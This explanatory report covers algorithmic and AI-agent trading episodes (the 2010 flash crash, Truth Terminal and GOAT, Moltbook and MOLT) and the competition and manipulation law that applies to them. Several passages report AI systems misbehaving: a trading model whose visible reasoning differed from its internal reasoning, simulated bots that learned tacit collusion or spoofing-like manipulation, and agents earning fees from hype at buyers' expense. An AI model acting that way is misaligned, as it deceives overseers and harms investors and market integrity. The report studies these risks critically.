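Suppose a hypothetical fund has $100 million of its investors' money, holds $400 million of share A and is short $400 million of share B. Another fund with the same positions needs cash, so it sells A and buys back B. If this lowers A by 2% and raises B by 2%, the first fund loses $8 million on each, or 16% of its investors' money, even though the average share price hasn't moved. To bring each position back to four times its capital, which is now $84 million, it has to sell $56 million of A and buy back $72 million of B. Those trades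 push both prices further against every fund that still has the same positions.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) argue that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell quickly, probably because of losses in some unrelated market. In their account, its sales caused losses at similar funds, which then sold too.

The researchers had no access to any fund's positions, so they simulated five portfolios using well-known rules for choosing shares, such as buying companies that are cheap relative to the value of their assets. Three of the five lost money steadily through July, which suggests that someone was already selling similar portfolios. The researchers also analysed around 805 million trades and found two bursts of what looked like forced selling, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and the other from the opening of trading until 1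 p.m. on 6 August.

Khandani and Lo also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells shares that have just risen. It made money before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it, and it did better the longer it held its positions. They take this as a sign that market makers began pulling back on 8 August, leaving fewer traders to absorb the funds' sales.

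Goldman Sachs's finance chief said at the time that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", as quoted in an earlier paper by Khandani and Lo. If returns followed a bell curve, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the risk models were wrong because they had been fitted to years in which similar funds hadn't all needed to sell at once.

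The episode is a good example of correlated behaviour turning into a feedback loop. The funds had arrived at similar portfolios through similar research, and the losses then spread through prices, even though the funds hadn't copied one another's trades that week. But Khandani and Lo call their account speculative and tell readers to be sceptical of it. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even those directly involved may not have seen the whole picture. No one has publicly identified the first seller.

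### 6 May 2010: the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, in less than half an hour, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that September. They had trading records that identified individual accounts, so their reconstruction is much firmer than any explanation of August 2007.

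On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, a fund company wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall in the market. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) values the sale at $4.1 billion and identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In the company's previous sale on this scale, which used some manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

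The joint report's summary, reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes how the fund's program and other traders' programs affected one another:

1. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They don't like to hold large positions, so at about 2:41 they began to sell them again.
2. This selling increased the number of contracts traded, so the fund's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3%.
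3. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. With few other buyers left, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In one period of about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.
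5. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover.

The program's weakness was its use of trading volume to decide how much to sell. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to own them. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the joint report's warning that in volatile markets high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity".

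A separate crisis occurred in individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and market makers widened their spreads or withdrew. Orders to sell at any price then traded against placeholder bids as low as a cent, which market makers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

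Few people dispute this sequence, but they disagree about what caused the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed replied that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. Several traders interviewed for Euromoney's *Securities trading* also doubted that the fund was to blame.

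The fund's sales are better compared with trading by buyers who wanted to keep their contracts and sellers who wanted to get rid of theirs than with the day's total volume, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. According to the joint report, between 2:32 and 2:45 those sellers sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, including about 35,000 from the fund, while those buyers bought a net total of only about 50,000. Without the fund, the sellers would have sold about 45,000, fewer than the buyers bought. The fund's program therefore looks important, but not sufficient to cause the crash, since it sold more than half of its contracts after the price reached its lowest point, while the market was recovering.

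High-frequency traders' role is also disputed. Paul Zubulake, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, told WatersTechnology that the report had cleared them of responsibility and that there had been no market manipulation. According to Aldridge, a 2017 paper on the crash by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't trigger it but made it worse. The traders' behaviour fits what Brogaard and colleagues found in less dramatic episodes, where fast traders absorb a shock to one stock but not to many.

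Zubulake was too confident about manipulation. Although investigators had detailed records, American authorities did not accuse Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash until 2015, five years later. They alleged that he had used a program to post large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to wire fraud and spoofing, the name for this kind of manipulation. How much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May is still disputed.

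### 23 April 2013: a false tweet

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers took control of the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the S&P 500 fell by nearly 1%, briefly erasing around $136 billion of its companies' value. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes.

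The cause of this fall is unusually clear. When a price moves after a post, both may be reactions to the same real event, but here no such event had happened. The quick recovery also suggests that the tweet caused the fall.

It is much less clear who sold. Commentators blamed programs that scan Twitter for alarming words, and such a program could have sold before a person had finished reading. But people also saw the tweet, and some could trade within seconds. Market makers may have withdrawn their orders until they knew more, and then modest selling would have moved the price a long way. Programs that read no text would also have reacted to the falling price. Each of these would produce much the same price chart, so the chart can't show how much of the fall came from programs reacting to one another.

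The episode demonstrates only half of the feedback loop between posts and prices. A single false post from a trusted account was enough to move the market, but denials arrived before the falling price had much time to prompt more alarming posts.

### Language-model agents trading live

The programs in these episodes were not language-model agents. The main public evidence on how such agents trade in real markets comes from live arenas, where several trade at once and anyone can follow the results. Ren and colleagues review these arenas in their November 2026 survey.

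In Alpha Arena, six leading models used real money to trade crypto perpetuals, which are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. For each decision, an agent gave its trade, the size, the amount of borrowing, a justification, a confidence score and a plan for closing the position. Most models lost money over the short season, and those with higher confidence scores didn't perform better. In one test, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning, so the justifications may not show why the agents traded as they did. The trades are more reliable evidence because a public blockchain recorded them.

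The other arenas have mostly measured skill too. AI-Trader found that more generally intelligent models weren't necessarily better traders, and that controlling risk made good results last across markets. Agent Market Arena found that an agent's design affected its profits more than its underlying model did. If design also determines when agents buy and sell, two firms using the same model might trade quite differently, but the arena's finding is only about profits.

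None of this shows whether the agents influence one another. Six agents trading in a large crypto market are unlikely to move the price enough for the others to notice. They might still crowd into the same trades, and economists have a standard way to measure that. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny published it in 1992 in a study of American pension funds. For one asset in one period:

herding measure = | share of traders who bought − average share across all assets | − the gap expected by chance

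The last term is necessary because small groups often look united by accident. If six agents each toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the share who buy will differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points on average. Suppose six agents trade four coins in a week:

| Coin | Agents who bought | Gap from the average of 50% | Expected by chance | Herding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 6 | 33 | 16 | 18 |
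| B | 1 of 6 | 33 | 16 | 18 |
| C | 3 of 6 | 0 | 16 | −16 |
| D | 3 of 6 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The average across all four coins is about 1 percentage point, which six independent agents might easily produce, although coins A and B alone would suggest herding. If instead 6, 0, 5 and 1 agents had bought the four coins, the average would be 26 points. Even that would be weak evidence of herding unless the same pattern appeared over many weeks.

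The herding measure can't distinguish herding from other correlated behaviour. Six agents that never looked at one another's trades would score highly if they all ran the same model on the same news. The measure also misses the most dangerous case, in which every agent sells every coin. The share of agents who bought is then zero for each coin and zero on average, so the measure is zero. A study of whether agents might cause a crash would therefore also need to check whether they reduce their total holdings at the same time.

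Ren and colleagues found no study that applies this measure to live trading by agents. The blockchain records from Alpha Arena would allow a small test, but six agents are too few to represent a market. Ren and colleagues also found no study that records coordination between agents at different firms in a live market, information a regulator would need after a crash. The same gap limits any explanation of the fall in technology shares in autumn 2026, because a price chart can't show whether AI agents contributed.

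## Bots that trade and post: cases from crypto markets and agent social networks

Crypto markets leave a fuller public record than stock exchanges. Anyone can see which wallet created a token, which wallets hold it and when they traded, and much of the promotion happens on public platforms. For each post, token launch and trade, the useful questions are therefore whether a program or a person was responsible and what record shows it. Often both were responsible, as when a person approves what a program writes or a program carries out a campaign that a person planned.

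### Social bots that promoted small companies' shares

Bots promoted shares on social media well before today's language models. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018), in *Cashtag piggybacking*, collected about 9 million tweets from May to September 2017 that contained cashtags, which are share symbols with a dollar sign in front, such as $AAPL for Apple. They found 1,926 bursts, or hours in which far more tweets than usual mentioned a share. Retweets made up 60% of the tweets in these bursts, compared with 23% in the whole collection.

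The tweets in these bursts often named a few large companies alongside many tiny ones, most of which traded on an over-the-counter market with loose listing requirements. The companies were mostly in unrelated industries. Cresci and colleagues conclude that somebody was using the popularity of large companies to get small ones noticed.

They then examined the 25,957 accounts behind the 100 largest bursts, using a system that detects groups of accounts with suspiciously similar sequences of actions. It labelled 18,509 of them, or 71%, as bots. Over the following months, Twitter itself suspended 48% of the accounts labelled as bots but only 8% of the others, which partly supports the labels. However, people paid to retweet the same posts might also look alike to the system. The 71% applies only to the largest bursts, not to all tweets about shares.

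Programs probably did most of the retweeting, but the tweets don't show who chose the shares or whether that person owned any. Cresci and colleagues didn't measure whether the shares rose in price, so the study is evidence of promotion but not of successful manipulation. They say, without testing the claim, that trading algorithms bought shares in Cynk Technology, an obscure company that was briefly worth $6 billion in 2014, after detecting a fake online discussion. They also link the 2010 flash crash to a program that misread information from the web, but this doesn't match the regulators' reconstruction of the crash.

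### Bots that bid against one another on Ethereum

Bots can also send signals through their bids. Ethereum is a public blockchain that can run exchanges as programs. When Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues studied it for *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), computers called miners added a block of transactions about every 15 seconds, usually putting those with the highest fees first. Transactions were publicly visible while they waited to be added.

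Suppose a token costs 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) on one exchange, and a buyer on another exchange is offering 3. The first bot to buy and resell the token earns 1 ether, and every later attempt fails. Bots therefore compete by offering higher fees, and each can see what the others last offered.

In November 2018, someone offered ten times the market price for an obscure token, apparently by mistake. Buying the token elsewhere and selling it to them would earn about $267. Two bots opened with bids of about 25 gwei, a unit for the fee per step of computation. One raised its bid to 28.75, and the other bid 28.81 about a twentieth of a second later. The winning bid, 134.02, came after five seconds and cost its sender about $5. The loser paid about $1.50 for its failed transaction. The two placed 85 bids in under 14 seconds, so the bidding must have been automated. The blockchain keeps only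 the final bids, so researchers recorded the rest by running up to six computers on the network for nine months.

Bots that outbid each other too eagerly hand most of the profit to the miner. Daian and colleagues describe a cooperative alternative:

1. The bots take turns to raise their bids by the smallest amount allowed. A block can arrive at any moment, so each bot has some chance of winning cheaply.
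2. If one bot raises its bid too early or by too much, the other immediately bids so high that no profit remains.

This is a grim trigger like the one the two speculators used earlier, but within a single auction. Daian and colleagues show that it can be an equilibrium under the conditions they measured, with 0.4 seconds between turns and a delay of about 0.1 seconds before a bot saw its rival's bid. If turns were 2 seconds apart and the delay were 3 seconds, cheating would be profitable.

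Small raises are important to this arrangement because they give a block more time to arrive while bids are low. The most common Ethereum software let a bot replace its bid only with one at least 12.5% higher. With minimum raises, a bid takes 17 rounds to grow about sevenfold, compared with five rounds if each raise is 50%.

Over time, nearly all the bots settled on raises of 12.5% or 15%, and the winners of contested auctions kept most of the revenue on average. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a move towards cooperation at the miners' expense, possibly without a private agreement. They don't claim the bots cooperated fully, since fully cooperating bots would have placed a single low bid and split the profit.

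Small raises are weak evidence of cooperation, though. A competitive bot that answers each rival bid as cheaply as possible will often raise by the minimum too. The bots also became faster and placed more bids per auction, which looks more like competition. Programmers could watch rival bots' bids and copy the size of their raises, so people, rather than the bots, may have produced the convergence. A stronger test would be to enter a bot that breaks the pattern and see whether its rivals punish it.

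Ethereum switched from mining to proof of stake in 2022. Daian and colleagues had expected sealed bids to become normal on proof-of-stake blockchains. Sealed bidding prevents bots from seeing one another's bids and using them as signals.

### Truth Terminal and the GOAT token

In October 2024, a language-model bot endorsed a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), and within days the token was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Rumours spread that the bot had created the token.

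The bot, Truth Terminal, posted on X. The crypto news site Unchained reports that its creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained it on a paper that he and a Claude model drafted about a mock religion based on an old internet shock image. The bot wrote the posts, but Ayrey approved them before they appeared, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The published posts therefore reflect both the bot's writing and Ayrey's choices, and the public record doesn't show which posts he rejected.

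On 10 October the account posted that "Goatseus Maximus" would fulfil a prophecy. A few hours later, a wallet whose address begins with EZX7c created the token on Pump.fun, a site for launching tokens. The blockchain does not show who owns the wallet. According to ForkLog, Ayrey said three days later that somebody else had made the token and tagged the bot, which then endorsed it. The bot explicitly endorsed the token on the day of the launch, according to Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*.

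There is little sign that the bot traded. People persuaded it to share a wallet address and sent it nearly two million GOAT, Blockworks reports. That was about 0.2% of the supply, and the wallet had sold none of it when Unchained checked about a week after the launch. Ayrey later disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, according to IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, and said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. At the highest price GOAT reached in its first nine days, his holding would have been worth about $800,000. Ayrey, who approved the bot's posts, therefore gained a financial interest in their effect, though the disclosure doesn't show whether he owned any GOAT when the bot endorsed it.

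GOAT's total value reached about $150 million within days, $346 million on 16 October and as much as $645 million within nine days of the launch. The bot endorsed the token at the very beginning, but much of the rise came later, when investors and news sites were discussing it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had given Ayrey and the bot $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. When Andreessen publicly denied any involvement with GOAT, one well-known trader replied that he didn't realise how high crypto traders could push the price of such a token.

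This suggests that human attention drove much of the rise, but it doesn't show what share. People also write about a token because its price is rising, so counting posts would not separate cause from effect. Comparing GOAT with similar tokens that people sent to the bot but that it never endorsed would be more informative. Even then, the bot may have endorsed GOAT because the token was already attracting attention.

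### Moltbook and the MOLT token

Technology entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*). Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum meant only for AI agents. Most of the active agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at intervals of four hours or more to read the forum and decide whether to post. Some agents appeared to found a religion or discuss their own consciousness, and screenshots spread quickly on X.

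A token called MOLT began trading on 30 January. Its trading volume passed $100 million within a day, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. DL News' *What is Moltbook?* reports that the token's total value reached $93 million before it fell by 75%, including a sharp drop on 2 February. By the next day, it was $25.7 million.

Neither outlet could confirm that Moltbook's team had launched MOLT or was connected to it. The promotion DL News identifies came from people and companies. Base, the Coinbase network on which MOLT traded, posted about the token on X, and the crypto billionaire Justin Sun appeared to support it after an exchange announced its listing.

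### Which agents posted on their own?

A post on Moltbook wasn't necessarily written by an agent. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a Tsinghua University study, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate autonomous from human-directed posting. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person may prompt it at any time.

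For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, and Li treated accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous. Gaps of 0.5, 12, 1, 0.5 and 6 hours have the same average but give a score above 1, which Li treated as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

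Li did not know the true status of any account, so the method's main test is a natural experiment. After researchers exposed the security flaw, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to Li, and reset every agent's login. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first.

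The shutdown alone may have produced this result. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores zero, but adding one 44-hour gap to ten four-hour gaps raises its score to about 1.5. A version of the study that Li dated 7 February describes using all of an account's posts and mentions no correction for the shutdown. Without a correction, even a very regular agent would tend to look human-influenced if it posted both before and after the shutdown.

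The study also contradicts itself. The 12 February version reports in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that agents on a regular schedule resumed before people returned. It compares the 87.7% with an overall figure of 36.9%, although its own overall figure is 54.8%. The start and end times it gives for the shutdown are 68 hours apart, not 44. It also counts 101 comments by the four busiest accounts on 2 February, during the reported shutdown.

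In the 7 February version, accounts with irregular timing posted more promotional content and more often belonged to owners with no followers on X, which seemed to support the timing method. The later version, which had more data, found neither link. The 15.3% and 54.8% are therefore very rough guides. Even if some accounts did return early, that would show only that their owners were paying attention, not that the owners wrote the posts.

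The evidence is much clearer for the four busiest commenters, which wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all those Li collected up to 5 February. Almost all of their comments with readable dates came on 5 February, at an average of more than one a second, which only programs could have managed. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li first attributed all four accounts to one human operator, but later found that their comments varied enough that there could have been several. The 131,399 comments are only about 3% of the 3.86 million posted in the forum's first two weeks.

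### Did the agents move the price of MOLT?

These events can be read as agents forming a society whose conversations moved a market. Some agents were certainly involved with tokens. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists two such accounts among the forum's best connected, one that offered to help agents launch tokens and another that offered to tip them in MOLT. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) analysed 2.19 million posts from 61 days and found that 62.8% were part of a procedure for creating tokens, in which the post itself is the instruction.

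But these posts mostly concerned other tokens, and many came long after MOLT's crash. Ayan also found that only 3.6% of agents both created tokens this way and took part in ordinary conversation, so most of the forum's token activity came from agents that didn't join the discussions.

The other reading is that people were speculating on a story about agents. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), only 35 of 137,485 posts explicitly discussed the MOLT token. Other agents gave posts about crypto an average score of 34, compared with 96 for the rest. There is also little evidence that the agents formed a society. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents barely adapted to one another and that none kept a lasting influence. The surge of comments on 5 February came too late to explain MOLT's rise or its crash.

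MOLT's later history also fits the second reading. In March 2026 Meta bought Moltbook, and within a day MOLT rose 260% to a value of $12 million before falling 35%, according to a news feed from the security company CertiK. The token was therefore worth about $3.3 million before the rise, 96% below its peak. Traders seem to have been reacting to news of the purchase, even though MOLT had no confirmed connection with Moltbook.

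Speculation on a story is the better-supported explanation, but people shared the agents' posts, and the publicity probably brought in buyers. An agent could have affected MOLT's price this way without mentioning the token or owning any. In some cases a person may have written the post or told the agent what to write. Li traced six of the forum's viral themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account, though this finding depends on the doubtful timing method.

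It is also unclear who bought MOLT. The buyers may have included trading bots that reacted to its price or to posts on X, but wallet addresses alone can't show whether they did. Linking wallets to Moltbook accounts would show whether the forum's agents traded the token, and the order of their posts and trades would show whether trades tended to follow posts or the reverse.

### Agents that earn money from tokens

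Some agents had a more direct financial interest. Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation created an agent with its own crypto wallet in January 2026. A day later, someone else launched a token called CLAWD and directed all of its trading fees to the agent. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent created the token, according to The Defiant. By 3 February, CLAWD was the most traded token on Clanker, the launch service that MOLT also used.

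Another service, Clawnch, let agents on Moltbook and other platforms launch tokens and collect the fees. By the same date, agents had launched over 8,600 tokens and earned more than $1.3 million, or about $150 per token. Base's documentation now describes an index of about 140,000 tokens from Clawnch, Moltbook and several related sources.

Byrd's simulated bot earned more when its posts moved the price in its favour, but an agent that collects fees earns from every trade, whether the price rises or falls. It may therefore do best by attracting as much attention as possible, even if the people who buy the token lose money.

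These agents could post and receive money, but The Defiant's report doesn't show that any of them bought or sold a token they had promoted. An investigator can use blockchain records to confirm that an agent's wallet received fees, and can check the forum to see what its account posted. But to find out whether the agent or its owner decided to launch a token, the investigator would need the owner's instructions and the agent's logs, which are usually private.

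## Rules and safeguards, and the evidence that they work

An owner's instructions and an agent's logs also matter in court, because most competition law requires proof of an agreement and much of the law on market manipulation requires proof of intent. Bots that learn through trial and error to hold back from competing may leave no evidence of either.

### When parallel behaviour becomes an agreement

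Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that rivals do not conspire merely by knowingly behaving alike. In *Twombly* (2007), it added that a lawsuit must allege facts beyond the parallel behaviour itself that suggest an agreement. Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", such as an exchange of confidential data, or a price rise that would have lost a firm money unless its rivals had promised to follow.

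Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", and the UK's Competition Act 1998 uses nearly the same words. A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, but the EU's Court of Justice still requires some contact between the firms. It allows each firm to adapt to what its rivals do or will probably do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court ruled that parallel prices prove collusion only if collusion is the only plausible explanation.

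Even slight contact can support a finding of collusion. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court held that national judges could presume an agency had taken part in collusion if it knew of the message and did not object, but that sending the message did not prove the agency had read it. The problem is harder when language-model agents email one another, because a court would have to decide whether a firm "knows" something that only its agent has read.

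A collusion case can depend heavily on records of what traders said, as one involving Nasdaq did in the 1990s. Nasdaq shares then traded in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, market makers almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5. After newspapers reported the finding, market makers started using odd eighths in several well-known shares, and spreads narrowed. The pattern aroused suspicion, but the Justice Department's 1996 case against 24 firms relied heavily on tapes of traders pressing others to keep to the convention, and there would have been no such tapes if bots had learned the convention from prices.

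The speculators in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market did roughly this. Without any contact with each other, they learned to punish aggressive trading, so they would probably pass both the American and the European test. A case against American share traders could also fail earlier, because the Supreme Court held in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) that securities law displaces antitrust law where the two clearly conflict.

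### When trading becomes manipulation

Several American manipulation rules depend on the trader's purpose. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act bans a series of trades that moves a share's price if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The ban on spoofing in futures markets applies to orders that a trader places intending to cancel them. Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule, requires an intent to deceive, although most appeal courts also accept extreme recklessness. A firm that told a bot to maximise profit might therefore escape liability if it didn't know the bot had learned to spoof, though it might still be liable if it had ignored warnings about the bot.

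The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, does not generally require intent, though criminal cases still do. Article 12 covers any trade, order or other behaviour that is likely to give a misleading signal about an asset's price or to hold the price at an artificial level, with an exception for legitimate reasons and accepted practices. It also covers people who buy an asset, give an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect without disclosing their position. Byrd's simulated bot may have learned to do something close to this, and a regulator wouldn't need to show that anybody had planned it.

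The legal gap for manipulation is mainly in American law and in criminal law, while the gap for tacit collusion exists in both America and Europe. Article 12 might cover the planning programs that pushed a price up and then sold, but it is hard to accuse a speculator of creating an artificial price because it bought 3 units when it could have bought 4.

### RealPage and California's AB 325

Rules on pricing software have moved furthest in housing. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on their leases and that the software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. Under the settlement that the two sides proposed to the court in November 2025, RealPage admits no wrongdoing but accepts these limits:

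- The software can't use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old.
- The models can't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and also bans coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff must describe a plausible conspiracy but doesn't have to allege facts that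 tend to rule out independent action.

Two trading firms that license the same agent might well be using a common pricing algorithm, because the statute isn't limited to algorithms that use confidential data. They would break this law only if they also conspired or coerced someone. Using the same software doesn't by itself violate federal law either. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

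RealPage's terms and AB 325 both cover software that several competitors share. Neither would stop two firms from each building their own program that learns to compete less aggressively from public prices alone.

### Should liability depend on results?

Goldstein argues that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent because people find it hard to sustain collusion without talking. Simulated programs can do so, and Goldstein writes that the approach therefore "may need to be amended when dealing with non-human players". Goldstein doesn't propose a replacement test. One option would be to hold firms liable for outcomes such as profits above the competitive level.

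In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner made the classic objection to banning sellers from considering their rivals' reactions when they set prices. A seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore those reactions, so the ban would require it to behave irrationally. Stephen Breyer, then an appeal court judge, agreed in *Clamp-All* (1988). He called this kind of pricing undesirable, but thought it nearly impossible to devise a remedy that a court could enforce.

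The objection is stronger in financial markets. In Dou and colleagues' low-noise market, collusion raised profits by only about 10%. A court would have to detect this small difference without knowing the competitive level, and then rule out better information as the cause. A firm that lost might not know how to obey the ruling, because nobody could tell it how much a competitive trader would have bought.

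A second argument is that existing duties make firms answer for their algorithms. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested in 2017 that people replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". By her reasoning, if a person may not collect competitors' secret pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, software may not either. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes a 2024 speech in which Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee took a similar view of trading. Speaking personally, Hall said that a manager who picks a complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any problem the difference between them causes.

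Regulators have enforced such duties without proving intent. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created a $444 billion order. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but its trading program sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, and Nordic share prices briefly plunged. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024, largely for weak controls.

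Citigroup's controls had failed, but if two firms' programs both held back, each firm would find that its own program sent no erroneous orders, stayed within its limits and made money. Hall's principle makes somebody responsible for harmful conduct, but it doesn't settle whether holding back is unlawful.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a more workable rule in 2018, a ban on pricing algorithms that support collusion, such as those that punish a rival for competing. A regulator can test a program for this by rerunning its past decisions with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human trader. The test would catch the price triggers in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. It would miss over-pruning, and probably Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers, which kept prices high but hardly reacted when a rival cut its price. These gaps seem acceptable in a rule that firms can follow.

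### What supervisors have done

Supervisors have mostly extended their existing rules for algorithms. The EU's MiFID II directive defines algorithmic trading as any trading in which a program automatically determines an aspect of an order beyond where to send it (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). A language-model agent that chooses the size or timing of its orders meets this definition. Firms must already have controls that keep their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, and they must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

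In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a non-binding briefing to help national supervisors apply these rules more consistently (ESMA, 2026). It includes a section on AI and draws lessons about pre-trade controls from the 2022 Nordic crash. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the briefing says that compliance staff need at least a general understanding of their firm's trading systems, and that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Those explanations may be hard to check, because Ren and colleagues found that an agent's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it is colluding.

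The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other agencies in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves which controls such tools need. The guidance does advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same assumptions or data, but a bank can do this only for its own models. The guidance is also not enforceable and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic AI.

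The Bank of England has paid the most attention to how agents behave as a group. In April 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. The Bank's tests with other institutions will focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

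Breeden (2026) asked in a June speech, *Agents of change*, whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden said that this work, which includes Project Logos, could also examine whether agents' goals should include public policy objectives. These ideas are still under study. Breeden also doubted that a person could realistically oversee every action an agent takes.

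A switch that turned off only AI agents could make a crash worse by removing market makers, as firms' automatic pauses did in the 2010 flash crash. Halting all trading avoids this problem because nobody can sell into an empty order book.

The committee's public tone has become more concerned. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning is compatible with the earlier statement because it was about possible risks rather than current ones.

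The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed two weeks later. According to Business Quarter, the committee judged that agents still have a limited role in systemically important functions, but warned that they could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one works as intended. Rules designed to detect malfunctions would miss this risk.

### Which remedies reduce selling in simulations

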